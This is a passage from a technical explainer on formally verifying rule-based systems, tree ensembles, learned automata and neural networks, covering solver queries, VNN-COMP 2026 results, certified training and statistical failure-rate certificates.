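Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language, but Cedar's designers could create their own, and they left out features so that a solver could settle every question about what remained. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language without general loops or side effects, in which the order of the policies makes no difference. It has only basic text matching, and its searches can only test whether something belongs to a set or a group. Cedar policies translate into formulas that are sound, complete and decidable, so a solver given enough time always reaches a correct answer, whether that answer is yes or no.

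In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but never in a circle, so a policy that applies only if team A is in team B and team B is in team A can never apply. Unless the solver is given this rule, it will report a case where the policy does apply, and the developer gets a false alarm. The rule can be written as "for every team *t*, *t* is not inside itself", plus a similar constraint for chains of teams. But constraints that begin with "for every" make the problem undecidable. No algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases, and the solver may run out of time or return "unknown". Because a policy without loops can refer to only finitely many users and teams, Cutler and colleagues avoid "for every" by writing the constraint once for each of those, here for A and B. In their tests on three example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

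The guarantee still depends on details of the language that a policy author may not expect. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a policy meant to refuse a request has no effect if it causes an error. Cedar has a separate checker that catches most such errors in advance, for example a reference to an attribute that doesn't exist.

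The translation into formulas has a proof of correctness, which the developers wrote in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. AWS concludes that the results of the analysis exactly match how policies behave in production. This goes slightly further than the proof, because Cedar's production engine is written in Rust, and a large programme of random tests, not a proof, connects it to the Lean version. Those tests had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024, which shows that they are worth running and that the two versions don't match automatically.

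### What can be decided in richer rule languages

Unlike Cedar, Datalog lets rules refer to themselves. A typical rule is "A user can read a folder if the user can read the folder that contains it", which works however deep the folders go. Evaluation on given data always ends, because the rules can only combine existing names and there are finitely many combinations. Cutler and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Oded Shmueli that no algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs give the same results on all possible data. They give this as a reason why an analyser would be hard to build for Rego, a popular policy language based on Datalog. Backes and colleagues, however, write that several policy languages use Datalog because it makes verification efficient. They can both be right, because checking who can read the payroll folder today takes little computation, but there is no general method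 for checking that a rewritten set of rules would give the same results for every possible arrangement of folders.

Answer set programming lets rules express choices and exceptions, so one program can have several acceptable outcomes, called answer sets, or none at all. For example, if a rule has the shop pay either in cash or in vouchers, each option appears in its own answer set. The collection of answer sets is a behavioural envelope. To find out whether a forbidden outcome is possible, the programmer adds a constraint that keeps only answer sets with that outcome, and checks whether any remain. Solvers first replace every variable with concrete names from a finite list, so the search always ends, although it can take exponential time. The result covers only that list, so a proof for 50 named accounts doesn't automatically extend to a 51st. If the rules can keep constructing new objects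 without limit, even the existence of an answer set becomes undecidable.

Production rules, the "if this, then do that" rules of many business systems, are the hardest of these to analyse because they change the data that triggers other rules. Suppose one rule pays customers whatever the shop owes them, and another credits $5 to anyone whose payment went out late. If payments always go out late, the two rules trigger each other for ever, and the total paid grows without bound even though no single payment breaks the $500 limit. Rules that can add to counters and test them for zero can imitate any computer program, so it is undecidable in general whether they will stop or ever reach a forbidden state. People can still prove a specific property, by hand or with a tool, using Lamport's method of finding a condition that holds at the start and that no rule can make false. They can also use a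 solver to check whether anything goes wrong within a fixed number of rule firings, for example the first 20, but the result doesn't cover later firings.

### Tree ensembles: rules that nobody wrote

Some learned components also consist of rules. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the groundwater is less than 2.5 metres deep, and each path through the tree is a rule that ends in a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. The rules come from training data, so nobody has read them before the component runs, but each one is simple enough for a solver to handle.

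Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, tested this on models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The training data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest riverbank or similar open edge, slope, and strength of shaking. One model was an ensemble of 100 trees made with XGBoost, a widely used training program. Kumar translated each tree into nested if-then-else expressions, with 2,380 end points in total, and asked the solver Z3 whether the sum could violate any of four specifications:

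- **A.** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model doesn't predict sliding.
- **B.** Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **C.** Sites more than 2.5 km from an open edge with shaking below 0.35 g are safe.
- **D.** The same as C, but only for nearly flat ground.

D follows from C, so a model that fails D also fails C. The ordinary XGBoost model, which classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly, failed all four tests, and Z3 found each counterexample within a second. For A, the counterexample was a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres where the model predicted a 52% chance of sliding.

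Kumar's other results suggest that the problem extends more than a millimetre from the threshold. The model also predicted sliding with 91% confidence at a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, and it failed A at every threshold Kumar tried between 3 and 6 metres.

XGBoost has a training option that forces an input to affect the score in only one direction. A model trained with this option for depth, distance and shaking met specification B but still failed A, C and D, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. The option can make deep groundwater lower the score, but it can't guarantee that the score ends up below the cut-off when all the other inputs raise it.

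The time needed to prove B depended heavily on how the question was posed. Like the monotonicity query for refunds, B compares two runs of the same model, so the direct query contains all 100 trees twice, and Z3 took 480 seconds to answer it. But if no single tree gives a lower number for stronger shaking, then neither does their sum, so the trees can be checked one at a time. This took 0.6 seconds in total. If one tree had failed, the other 99 might still have compensated for it, and Kumar would have needed the slow query to find out.

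Kumar also tested explainable boosting machines, which add up values from lookup tables that each cover one or two inputs. The unrestricted version failed all four specifications, and one of its queries took about 22 minutes. A version with all four effects forced into the physically expected direction met B, C and D but narrowly failed A, with a predicted chance of 50.3% at 5.003 metres. It classified 67.2% of the test sites correctly. None of the 33 models in the study both exceeded 80% accuracy and met all four specifications. Perhaps the banned patterns are partly real features of the Christchurch data, in which case some of the specifications may be too strict. The thresholds are local engineering judgements, and only four of the training sites fall in the region that C describes.

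The study also compared the solver, Z3, with brute force. Kumar evaluated the XGBoost model on an evenly spaced grid of 1.6 billion points, which took 184 seconds and found no violation of C. Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed the violations because they occur only within a five-metre range of distances to the open edge, which fell between neighbouring grid values.

### Learning the rules from outside

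These methods all require access to the rules. If an old system's documentation is lost, or a supplier keeps the rules secret, people have to infer the component's range of behaviour from observations of it. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) distinguishes active methods, which run experiments on the component, from passive methods, which use existing records.

The standard active method is the L* algorithm, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in 1987 (*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*). It applies to components with a finite number of internal states and assumes that somebody, called the teacher, can answer two types of question. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence of inputs and finds out how the component responds to it. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete model and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher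 supplies a sequence on which the model and the component differ. University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, presents the algorithm in roughly these steps:

1. Keep a list of access sequences, each of which leads to a different state, and a list of test sequences that tell states apart. Both lists start with only the empty sequence.
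2. Extend every access sequence by every possible input, and run all the tests from there. If the results match no known state, add the extended sequence to the list as a new state. Repeat until nothing new turns up.
3. The learner now knows where each input leads from each state. Draw that as a model and ask whether it is right.
4. If the answer is no, find the point in the counterexample where the model first goes wrong. This yields one new state and one new test. Return to step 2.

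Suppose a login component locks an account permanently after the fifth wrong password. The inputs are *w* (wrong password) and *r* (right password), and the learner can see whether the account is locked. Neither input locks the account at first, so the first model has one state and never locks. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample *wwwww*. From this the learner infers that one wrong password changes the component's state, because four more will then lock the account, whereas four from the start will not. The second model has two states but still never locks. The same counterexample refutes the second, third and fourth models, and each time the learner adds a state for one more wrong password. After the fourth rejection, it has separate states for zero to four wrong passwords. In step 2, the learner then adds one more *w* to the last of these and reaches the locked state. The fifth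 model has six states, and the teacher accepts it.

L* is efficient. The bounds in the Oxford notes give at most six equivalence queries and roughly 120 membership queries for a component with six states and two inputs. In this example, however, L* made progress only because the teacher knew about the lock.

### When equivalence is only tested

In practice there is no such teacher, because anyone who could answer equivalence queries would already have a model. People replace the equivalence query with a batch of tests and accept the model if it passes them all. Suppose the tests contain at most four login attempts. None of the 16 sequences of four attempts locks the account, so the first model passes and L* stops with a model in which the account never locks, even though the algorithm ran correctly and every answer it received was true.

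No finite set of tests avoids this entirely. For any finite test suite, one can construct a component that passes every test and still differs from the model (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*). More membership queries don't help either, since infinitely many models fit any finite set of answers (lecture notes, University of Warsaw).

A weaker guarantee survives if one can limit the number of states. Chow and Vasilevskii independently found a way to build a test suite from a model such that any component that passes, and has no more states than the model, must behave identically on all inputs. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) calls this W-method a celebrated result. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives the general form, which allows for *k* extra states:

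$$T = P \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W$$

Each test starts with a sequence from *P* that leads to a state of the model, continues with any *k* + 1 or fewer inputs, and ends with a sequence from *W* that identifies the state reached. For the one-state login model, *P* and *W* add nothing, so the suite consists of all sequences of up to *k* + 1 attempts. Testing up to four attempts corresponds to *k* = 3, and shows that the component either never locks or has more than four states, and the real component has six.

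With *k* = 5, the suite contains 64 sequences of six attempts and is certain to detect the lock. But the number of tests grows exponentially with *k*. With 20 possible inputs instead of two, *k* = 5 would require 64 million sequences. Someone also has to justify the choice of *k* from outside knowledge, since test results can't show how many states remain undiscovered. In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) had this difficulty with a component in Océ's printers and copiers. The learning software was very effective at constructing models, but finding counterexamples to the wrong ones was hard. They eventually succeeded, but Kruger and colleagues say that a day is often too short to learn the whole model of a large system in real use.

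Outside knowledge can also make the suite smaller. Kruger and colleagues consider systems in which an error is always followed by more errors, as when a network connection has closed. They cut each test off after the first error and prove that the shorter suite still finds every faulty system of this type. If the tester also knows exactly which inputs cause errors, the suite can shrink further. In a toy version of the TLS security protocol, it goes from seven tests to one. Across their experiments, such knowledge made learning between ten times and several orders of magnitude faster. These results assume that errors persist, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system that recovers from an error and then misbehaves.

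The alternative is a statistical guarantee. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples, where the aim is a model that is probably approximately correct. The reasoning is the same as for the 3,000 randomly drawn refund requests, but the learner may present many models, so the tests must become slightly stricter each time. Let ε be the largest acceptable fraction of sequences on which a model is wrong. To keep the total risk of accepting a worse model below δ, it is enough to test the *i*-th model on

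$$q_i \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

sequences. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first model needs about 3,700. No limit on the number of states is necessary, but the errors that remain can be the ones that matter. If fewer than one in a thousand login sequences contains five wrong passwords, the model with no lock counts as approximately correct. The people who do type five wrong passwords include everyone who is trying to break in.

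Invariant mining is a passive method that doesn't aim for a complete model. Its best-known tool is Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed from the late 1990s. Daikon records the values of a program's variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each function, and compares them with a long list of candidate patterns, such as *x* is constant, *x* ≤ *y*, *y* = *ax* + *b*, or a list is sorted. It discards every candidate that a recorded value contradicts, along with those that could easily hold by chance. Given a year of refunds, it might report 0 ≤ *y* ≤ *p* and *y* ≤ 500, which make up most of the specification the shop needs. Given login records with at most four wrong passwords each, it might report that the number of failures never exceeds four and that no account is ever locked. The first may hold only for these records, and the second is false. Both look just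 like the useful results, so mined invariants are best treated as guesses. If the shop has the component's code, it can pass each guess to a verifier, which may prove it or return a counterexample, such as a fifth wrong password.

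## How is a property of a neural network proved?

A verifier proves that a network *f* gives only acceptable outputs on a set *B* of inputs by showing that no input in *B* leads to a forbidden output. This is the same kind of problem that an SMT solver was given for the refund rules, but here the formula contains all of the network's arithmetic.

Most tools start by looking for a counterexample, because finding one takes less computation than finding a proof. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at an input in *B*, calculates which small change would push the output furthest towards a violation, takes a step in that direction, and moves back to the nearest point of *B* if the step went outside. If the search finds nothing, the verifier attempts a proof.

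### Why each unit adds a case

Most of the networks in verification benchmarks consist of weighted sums and one nonlinear function, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). A ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output *z*. If the state of every unit is fixed, the rest of the network is linear, and linear programming can find its highest output quickly even with thousands of variables. Each unit whose state is unknown doubles the number of cases. The refund network with two layers of 50 units has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. An ACAS Xu network, with 300 units, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

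Most of these combinations never occur, and much of the work on verifiers looks for ways to skip them, but no known method can do so in every case. *Reluplex* proves that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

ReLU units can encode logic puzzles, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 if the statement "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false, and 0 if it is true. A network can compute one such term for each statement in a puzzle and subtract them all from 1, so that its output reaches 1 only if every statement is true. A second output adds up ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all inputs *x*. Each term is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive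 in between, so the specification rules out intermediate values by requiring this output to be zero.

This result concerns the worst case. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built this way from random puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved them all.

Reluplex extended the simplex method for linear programs. It treated the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, let their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repaired one violation at a time. It split a unit into two cases only if that unit kept needing repairs. On the ACAS Xu properties, the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, and three tools solved them all, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds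 on nearly all the problems and 25.4 seconds on one of the hardest. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup, but better ways of bounding a network's output probably explain more.

### A network small enough to do by hand

Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

This is the distance between the two inputs, so *y* never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove the weaker claim that *y* ≤ 1.5.

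The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which records only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. For *y* to reach 2, both units would have to output 1 at once, which would require *x*₁ to be 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. IBP can't rule this out because it doesn't record that one difference is the negative of the other.

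Linear relaxation keeps that information. If *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, then ReLU(*z*) lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2. Putting it in place of each unit gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \;=\; 1$$

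The inputs cancel, and the claim follows. CROWN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, does the same for deep networks. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unit with one of its lines until only the inputs are left, and only then inserts the ranges of the inputs. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for units that count positively towards the output and the lower line for those that count negatively. The slope α of the lower line can be chosen, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts it by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

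Splitting into cases also works, and even plain intervals are enough within each case. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit is off and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first unit is off and the same argument applies with the inputs swapped.

Zonotopes track the dependence between quantities in another way. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a list of linear expressions that share the same noise terms. Each noise term *e*ᵢ stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The inputs become *x*₁ = 0.5 + 0.5*e*₁ and *x*₂ = 0.5 + 0.5*e*₂, so the first difference is 0.5*e*₁ − 0.5*e*₂ and the second is exactly its negative. An undecided ReLU adds a new noise term to cover the gap between its two lines, which in this case have slope 0.5:

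$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e$$

In the sum, *e*₁ and *e*₂ cancel, leaving *y* = 0.5 + 0.25*e*₃ + 0.25*e*₄, which lies between 0 and 1. Noise terms accumulate in a deep network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions heuristics that limit their number, which makes the calculation faster but the bounds looser.

Star sets are similar, but they also carry a list of linear constraints, so a verifier can split one in two at an undecided ReLU without losing precision. In the example, one star set contains the inputs with *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and the other contains the rest. Together they describe exactly which outputs are possible, and if the property fails, the verifier can also use them to find every input that breaks it.

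| Method | What it records | Bound on *y* | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | Lowest and highest value of each unit | 2 | No |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | A line above and a line below each unit | 1 | No |
| Zonotopes | Linear expressions with shared noise terms | 1 | No |
| Star sets, cut at every undecided ReLU | The exact set of outputs | 1 | For ReLU networks |
| Linear bounds with splitting | Lines, plus the cases chosen so far | 1 | For ReLU networks |

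All five methods are sound. An incomplete one can fail to prove a true property however much time it is given, because it computes one bound and then stops.

### Branch and bound

The lines happened to give the exact answer for *y*, but often they don't. Take

$$g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le z \le 1$$

which is zero up to *z* = 0, rises to 0.5 and falls back to zero at *z* = 1. The best bound that the lines can give is *g* ≤ 0.75, with α = 0.25 for the second unit. If the requirement is *g* ≤ 0.6, linear relaxation fails even though the property is true.

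Splitting on the sign of *z* makes the proof succeed. For *z* ≤ 0, both units are off and *g* is 0. For *z* ≥ 0, the first unit is on, so it needs no approximation, and the second can be replaced by its lower line with α = 0.5. The bound becomes *z* − (*z* − 0.5) = 0.5. One split was enough, although two units could in principle have required four cases.

Branch and bound repeats this step:

1. Compute a bound for the whole set *B*. If it proves the property, stop.
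2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If there is one, stop.
3. If neither works, split the problem in two and return to step 1 for each part.

The property holds once every part has a proof. The verifier that could only prove a bound of $530 for the trained refund component would keep splitting until the bound in every part fell below $500.

A verifier can split a problem into parts by fixing whether a ReLU is active or inactive, or by halving the input range. PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks, such as ACAS Xu with its five inputs, and the units of larger ones. Splitting on units makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because linear programming gives the exact answer for any part in which every unit is fixed, but it may require an enormous number of parts. Networks with smooth functions, such as sigmoids, cannot be divided into a finite number of linear cases. Verifiers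 can still split the range of a smooth function to tighten the bounds, but they are not guaranteed to finish.

The method suits graphics processors, which can bound thousands of parts at once. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) identify memory as the practical limit. Standard implementations of IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN need all the weights and all the coefficients of the lines on a single processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread these matrices over several processors, using two techniques adapted from the training of large models. This allows larger networks to fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

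### What verifiers can do in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 tested 13 tools, while *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists seven in its final ranking. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks, with networks from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. The main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks, so the maximum total score was 2,400.

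| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, also won in 2025. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and its β part takes the cases chosen so far into account when computing the bounds. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the newcomer Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It came close to a tool with years of research behind it, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. SuperSimple is deliberately basic: it runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never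 splits. It still solved nearly half of the problems, so something like it is probably a good first tool for checking a new network.

The share of problems solved measures the verifiers more than the networks, because a counterexample counts as a solution. On safeNLP, the benchmark with the two chatbot filters, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored 100% by settling all 1,080 requirements, but the filters failed 662 of them and met only 39%. On a benchmark of networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved any property. All 50 problems about monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks also ended in counterexamples.

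### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The competition also included two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. They were roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties.

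(Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No other tool got beyond 123, and ACT incurred penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. Until somebody checks ACT's proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure.)

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformer benchmark also excludes every image for which a simple CROWN-like method can prove the property. But this filtering explains only part of the difference.

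How hard a property is to prove depends partly on how many units remain undecided. Some of the VGG properties allow changes to only one pixel of an input with 150,528 values. Most units can't switch on or off after such a small change, so the verifier can treat them as linear however many parameters feed into them. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting a network so that it computes the same outputs but some decided units become undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove.

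The kind of arithmetic a network uses also affects how hard it is to verify. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, then passes the results through softmax, which uses exponentials and a division. If *a* lies between −1 and 1, then *a* × *a* lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as independent gets a range from −1 to 1. The designers had already made these transformers easy to verify by the standards of the field, with two or three layers and three attention heads each, and a simpler form of normalisation than usual.

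A third factor is the size of the input set. One benchmark, on the stability of a drone's controller, uses a network with just 275 parameters, according to the competition's overview. The property has to hold across whole regions of the drone's possible states, not only near one recorded state. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, but no other tool proved any of them within the time limit of less than 30 seconds per problem. The number of inputs can matter as well, because fewer inputs leave fewer directions in which to split the input set. The four leading tools solved every problem on a set of networks with only two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, most of them zeros.

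Finally, a property is easier to prove if it holds by a wide margin. If the hand-worked example had required only *y* ≤ 2, plain intervals would have been enough.

### Training a network so that it can be proved

If loose bounds are the problem, one remedy is to train networks whose bounds are tight. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each training image. Certified training draws the box of permitted changes around the image, uses IBP to bound the outputs over the whole box, and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow. Some of these worst cases can never occur, so the network pays for the looseness of IBP as well as for its own weaknesses. A method called MTL-IBP softens this by mixing two errors:

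$$L = (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The first is the error on the worst input that an attack such as PGD has found, and the second is the largest error possible within the bounds that IBP computes. A larger κ makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP for VNN-COMP 2026 and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

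| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

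Networks trained in the ordinary way classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but verifiers can prove robustness at 8/255 for practically none of them. The certified network in the third row is nearly 40 percentage points less accurate, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 35.49% of the images. More computing time would hardly raise that figure, since only 1.34% of the queries timed out. For roughly 20% of the images, the network's answer is correct, but the verifier found a permitted change to the image that causes a misclassification.

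At 2/255, computing time matters much more. The wide network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the narrower one. If every query that timed out had ended in a proof, however, certified accuracy would have been 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrower one, so it is not currently known which is more robust.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. Kaulen built a benchmark of 60 problems from these models, weighted towards queries that had been slow or had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the problems, and SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved no properties.

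In principle, a network may not have to lose accuracy to be provably robust. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a theoretical result that for any network, there is another that behaves almost identically and whose robustness can be proved with interval bounds. This resembles the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. However, the construction probably needs a network that grows exponentially with the size of the input domain, so it offers little help in practice.

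### Proofs about transformers

Defining local robustness for a language model requires specifying which changes to a text are allowed. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for formal fairness certificates and addresses small changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, that can alter a model's prediction. A verifier can cover a word's synonyms by enclosing their embeddings in a set, which is similar to the boxes in safeNLP and has the same weaknesses. Inserting or deleting a word is harder to handle because it shifts the position of every later word, and transformers use positions in their calculations.

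The largest language model with proofs of this kind is probably OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs that the model's predicted next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. The method bounds the network's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input, over the whole range of these small changes, and represents the result as a zonotope.

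GPT-2 scores each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and bounding every score precisely would take far too long, so the method computes precise bounds only for a few leading candidates. These share their noise terms, so anything that affects two candidates equally cancels out when the method compares them, as in the hand-worked example. A cruder bound covers the rest of the vocabulary. In one setting, the method's verdict matched the reference result for 25 of 50 texts and was too cautious for the other 25, so it never certified a text wrongly by that reference. In each of the 25 overcautious cases, the precise comparison succeeded and only the crude bound failed.

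The reference isn't itself a proof. For BERT-tiny, a smaller model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence, it came from 2,000 random samples and a PGD search per input. Each GPT-2 certificate also covers only one token after one text. If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, guaranteeing a 500-token reply would take 500 certificates, and if one failed, the rest of the reply would have no guarantee.

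Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an explanation of this kind to prove lower bounds on the accuracy, across all inputs, of very small transformers trained to output the largest of *K* numbers. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers and *K* = 4 there are already 16.8 million sequences, and each further position multiplies that by 64.

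An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. If attention picks out the largest number and a later step copies it to the output, the proof can bound each step separately, without running the model on every sequence. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, which are small differences between the actual weights and the algorithm meant to explain them. These differences largely cancel out when the model runs. A short proof doesn't describe how they cancel, so its bound has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction, just as IBP had to allow for both units reaching 1 together.

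## What can be guaranteed by sampling when proof is out of reach?

Proofs about language models currently stop at around the size of GPT-2 and cover one token at a time. For a larger component, or one whose weights the supplier keeps secret, people test it on randomly drawn inputs and use the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The resulting statistical certificate consists of that limit, a confidence level and the distribution the inputs came from.

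### What a run of successes implies

The shop's 3,000 failure-free refund requests supported a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence. To see why, suppose the component fails on a fraction *p* of the distribution. A random request passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent requests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shop rules out every *p* for which this would be less than δ, here 0.05. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = δ gives the highest rate it can't rule out:

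$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.0998%. Since ln 20 is about 3, the limit after *n* such trials is about 3/*n*. Reaching a limit of one in a billion therefore takes about three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial per second. Aviation regulators ask for failure rates of about one in a billion per flight hour for the most serious failures, so testing alone can't supply the evidence.

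The 95% applies to a single test of a single component. If the shop trains 20 bad versions and tests each separately, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Anyone who picks the best of many versions therefore has to make each test stricter. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying limits on unsafe text, makes this correction for several configurations of a system together by controlling the chance that any of them gets a wrong certificate.

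If some trials fail, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published by two statisticians in 1934. Its upper limit is the rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would. With 50 trials, no failures give an interval from 0 to 7.1%, one failure gives 0.1% to 10.6%, and 25 failures give about 36% to 64%. (The 7.1% is slightly more than 3/50 because the interval divides the 5% risk of error between its two ends.)

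### Errors over many steps

A low failure rate per step can still be far too high for a long task. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, the chance that it gets through 1,000 independent steps without one is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

To raise this to 99%, the failure rate per step has to fall to about one in 100,000, and supporting a rate that low takes roughly 300,000 failure-free trials.

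In practice, steps are rarely independent, since an agent that misreads an order number in step 3 will probably get steps 4 to 10 wrong too. Adding up the steps' error rates gives an upper limit on the chance of any error without assuming independence, but for 1,000 steps at 0.1% each, that limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The rates must also be measured on the inputs that each step actually receives, including those spoiled by earlier mistakes. Sampling whole tasks is simpler. If 3,000 random tasks succeed, the 0.1% limit applies to the task directly, however the steps affect each other. With 1,000 steps per task, this takes three million steps of testing instead of 3,000.

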